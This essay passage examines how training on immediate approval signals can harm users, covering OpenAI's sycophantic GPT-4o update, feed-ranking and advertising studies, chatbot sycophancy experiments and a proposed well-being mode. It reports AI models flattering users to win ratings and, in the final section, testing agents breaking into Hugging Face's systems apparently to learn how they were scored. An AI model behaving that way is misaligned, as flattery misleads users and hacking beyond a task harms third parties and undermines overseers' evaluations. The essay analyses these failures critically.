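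Invented numbers can show how this could happen. In this example, the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the honest reply wins by 0.58 to 0.56. If they have 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.59 to 0.57. A threshold like this might also explain why each change in the update had looked beneficial alone. If two changes each moved 15% of the weight from the primary reward to signals like these ratings, the honest reply would still win when each change was tested separately, but the flattering reply would win once both were applied.

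Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It decided to launch the model based on the users' response, and later said that this decision was wrong.

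The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured what users liked at the time. A reply that gets a thumbs-up in training will probably get one in the test too. The expert testers used a different standard because they knew OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave. But they had only an impression, which is hard to defend when the figures are favourable.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. In its earlier account, OpenAI had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and it did not commit in either account to dropping thumbs ratings from training. Keeping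 them is defensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### What OpenAI's account can establish

OpenAI is the best source on what it changed and when, because outsiders cannot see its training records. Its admission that it overrode its own testers is also easy to believe, because it reflects badly on the company.

It is harder to tell from these accounts what caused the flattery. The rollback undid the whole update, so the improvement afterwards shows that something in the update was at fault, but not which part. OpenAI could have separated the causes by training several versions that each left out one change. Neither account describes such a comparison or gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became. OpenAI is suitably cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that users' feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

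Other evidence makes it plausible that the thumbs ratings contributed, but doesn't show how much. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to please simulated users when trained on the same kind of rating, and reward models trained on people's choices can give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

### When clicks and considered preferences differ

Feeds have a similar problem with clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied the bowl may love chips, or may hope someone takes the bowl away.

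In their model, a user with an impulsive self and a planning self scrolls through a series of items. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the planning self decides whether to leave. The planning self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how often impulse will take over, which gives the user more self-control than Locke's drunkard had.

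Let v be an item's average value to the planning self, and let W be the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the planning self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p. Then

average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the planning self wants. The second covers the rest of the visit, when the user gains nothing and loses W on every item. If the net value would be negative, the user does not visit.

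The table uses invented values of v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Average length of visit | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| Holds the planning self's interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.9 | 0.9 | User stays away | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content more tempting, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

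Tempting content can benefit the user. Suppose that in the same example v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a visit lasts 11 items and has a net value of 6. Visits are longest, at nearly 19 items, when p is about 0.9, but by then the net value has fallen to 0. A platform that raises p to lengthen visits therefore helps the user until p reaches 0.5, then makes them worse off.

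The platform in this model is run only to make its users happy, so the harm does not depend on greed. Calling the result harm relies on Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the planning self's preferences are the real ones, which a Cyrenaic would not share. The model also does not show how often real platforms are in this position. Finding out requires asking users what they want as well as watching what they do.

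### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Twitter, now X, ordered its main feed by predicting whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it, linger on it or otherwise engage with it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

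The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers usually vary.

| Measure | Difference from newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
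| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Users also said they slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline's selection. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted, but mainly in politics, where it selected for anger.

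Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, out of the same twenty or so. It had less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Apparently, people also favor agreement when they say what they want to read.

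A small change largely avoided this side effect. When a reader liked several tweets equally, the researchers broke the tie in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. With more choice, readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit captured each feed at only one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility. The effect they found on readers' feelings may therefore be short-lived.

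### Adverts that people learn to ignore

People who see many poor adverts gradually stop clicking on them, which researchers at Google call ads blindness. This can make a short A/B test misleading. Suppose a search page shows three adverts and users click on each 4% of the time, giving 12 clicks per 100 searches. Adding a fourth advert at first raises this to 16. But if users then grow wary and click on each advert only 3% of the time, the total falls back to 12. A week-long test would have shown a gain of a third, but in the long run the page has an extra advert and no more clicks.

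Running the test for longer is not enough. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that the gap between two groups also changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine, and that these changes can be larger than the slow change in users' habits.

Their solution was to show two groups of users different adverts for months and then show both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicks during this last period must come from what the users had learned. To follow the learning as it happened, they also picked a fresh set of users each day and showed them the same adverts as the long-term group, who were already used to them.

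Users' willingness to click on adverts moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of those they had seen or clicked on before. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measured quality by how relevant an advert was and how good a page it led to. Google built a formula that predicted the long-term change from immediately available measurements, and used such findings when deciding which adverts to show. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues said was good for users and for the business.

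Google could keep choosing adverts by an immediate score because the score now included a forecast of how each advert would affect users' later behaviour. Unlike most overseers' approval, the forecast had been tested in long experiments. The testing was slow, since each study took about three months and contributed a single data point. It was possible because a search engine can count the same simple action millions of times.

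The long-term measure was still clicks, which matter more to Google than to its users. Their interests happened to agree in this case, but fewer adverts are not always better for users. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes an experiment on another search engine that moved about 17% of the adverts in the main positions to less visible ones for some users. These users did not seem more satisfied, and over time they used the search engine less. Some of the adverts had probably been helping them find things.

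### What happens after a chatbot gives advice

It is much harder to measure what a conversation about a marriage or a career does to someone's life. Luettgau and colleagues tried to measure this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025). Participants talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers or relationships. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), they later reported that they had followed the advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result.

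A company that measured success by how often users took its chatbot's advice would have been pleased with this result. But the advice was not necessarily bad. One short conversation is a small part of a person's life, and sensible advice about sleep or a difficult manager might help without changing how someone rates their overall well-being. People may also say that they followed advice when they did so only loosely. They do not follow it blindly, at least on moral questions. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

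Sycophantic advice has clearer effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one of their examples, repeated by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

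An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute in which most readers of an online forum had judged one person to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either supported this person or agreed with the forum, and answered questions as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows how sycophancy affected participants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

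| Measure | Imagined dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people already had a view of what had happened. Even so, willingness to make amends fell by about 10% after one conversation. This may be partly because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things.

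People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Reactions like these would have counted as favorable results in OpenAI's A/B test.

The experiments have limits. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return, not to relying on a chatbot for months. The comparison chatbot was designed not to be sycophantic, so part of the difference may come from it making people more willing to apologise. In the participants' own disputes, nobody heard the other side, so some of the people who became less willing to make amends may have done nothing wrong.

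*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of studying effects over months, all of which have drawbacks. Randomised trials can isolate the effect of one kind of chatbot, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Records of ordinary use avoid these problems but cannot establish cause, and most belong to chatbot companies. Simulated users are inexpensive and harm no one, but their behaviour becomes unrealistic over long periods.

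How long a pattern lasts matters in itself. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who mentions signs of depression ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, but the same amount of text spread over ten weekly conversations is more worrying. Rating any single reply would not reveal this difference.

Google's design would suit chatbots well. A company could give two random groups different models for some months, then give both the same model and see how the groups differ. The hard part would be deciding what to measure, since clicks don't show whether, for example, a user's marriage has improved.

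### A mode trained for long-term well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that companies should offer at least one chatbot mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on and what role the chatbot plays, such as a "concierge" that does as it is told or a "coach" that challenges the user. Immediate preference would remain the goal for work such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge the result at once.

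Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, a comforting reply such as "they're probably just busy" is reasonable. Over several weeks, these replies may keep the user from facing the truth, but rating each reply separately will never penalise them for it.

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to train for the longer term. The cheapest is to reward habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Developers can score these habits in a single reply, but must first check that they predict better outcomes. A more expensive method trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it, and uses the predictions as rewards. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, for example by asking users weeks later whether they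 regret what they did.

Anderson and colleagues consider using potential-based shaping to turn a late outcome into earlier rewards. They note that this helps only with working out which reply deserves credit, so someone still has to define a good outcome.

One objection is that measurements of well-being are too noisy and too private to train on. People may not answer a follow-up survey, and a company that tried hard to find out how their lives were going would be spying on them. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and they want users to volunteer a minimum of information. They also point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits.

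That reply shows the current measure is bad, but a delayed measure could be bad too. Suppose a chatbot's advice helps 50 people and harms 50, and the survey is answered by 40% of those it helped but only 20% of those it harmed. The company hears from 20 satisfied users and 10 dissatisfied ones, and concludes that the advice works two times out of three. Training on such answers could favour advice that harms people who then stop using the product. The suggestion to use the surveys first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers have validated them, is therefore important.

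Critics also object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, hear the reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They admit this does not remove all paternalism, because the default setting and the names of the modes will still influence people's choices.

The mode is also weaker because users can switch it off. Someone who turns on the coach in a calm moment can turn it off at midnight when they want to hear that their angry message is fine. Ainslie's pigeons did better because their key removed the temptation. A delay before the mode switches off, agreed to by the user beforehand, might be a reasonable compromise.

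Others would leave training alone and change the product around the model, which is quicker. Anderson and colleagues reply that such changes will keep conflicting with a model that has learned to seek approval. The GPT-4o case gives this some support. OpenAI quickly reduced the harm by changing the model's standing instructions, but it still rolled the model back.

### Agents that tried to understand their scoring

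In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and judged in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. This failure differs from those described so far, which involve a score that arrives too soon.

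These agents kept working towards a score well beyond the limits of the task, and short-sightedness does not explain this. Breaking into another company's systems takes many steps, most of which earn no reward by themselves, so an agent that cared only about the next reward would have had little reason to begin. A longer horizon in training would not obviously have helped, and might have made such plans more attractive.

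The incident does not show how the agents came to behave this way, and METR's view of their motive is an inference. But the case is relevant to proposals to judge systems by later results. If a chatbot cannot influence the survey, users can correct it by reporting that they regret its bad advice. An agent that can break into computers may be able to find out how the later judgement works, and perhaps change the records used to make it.
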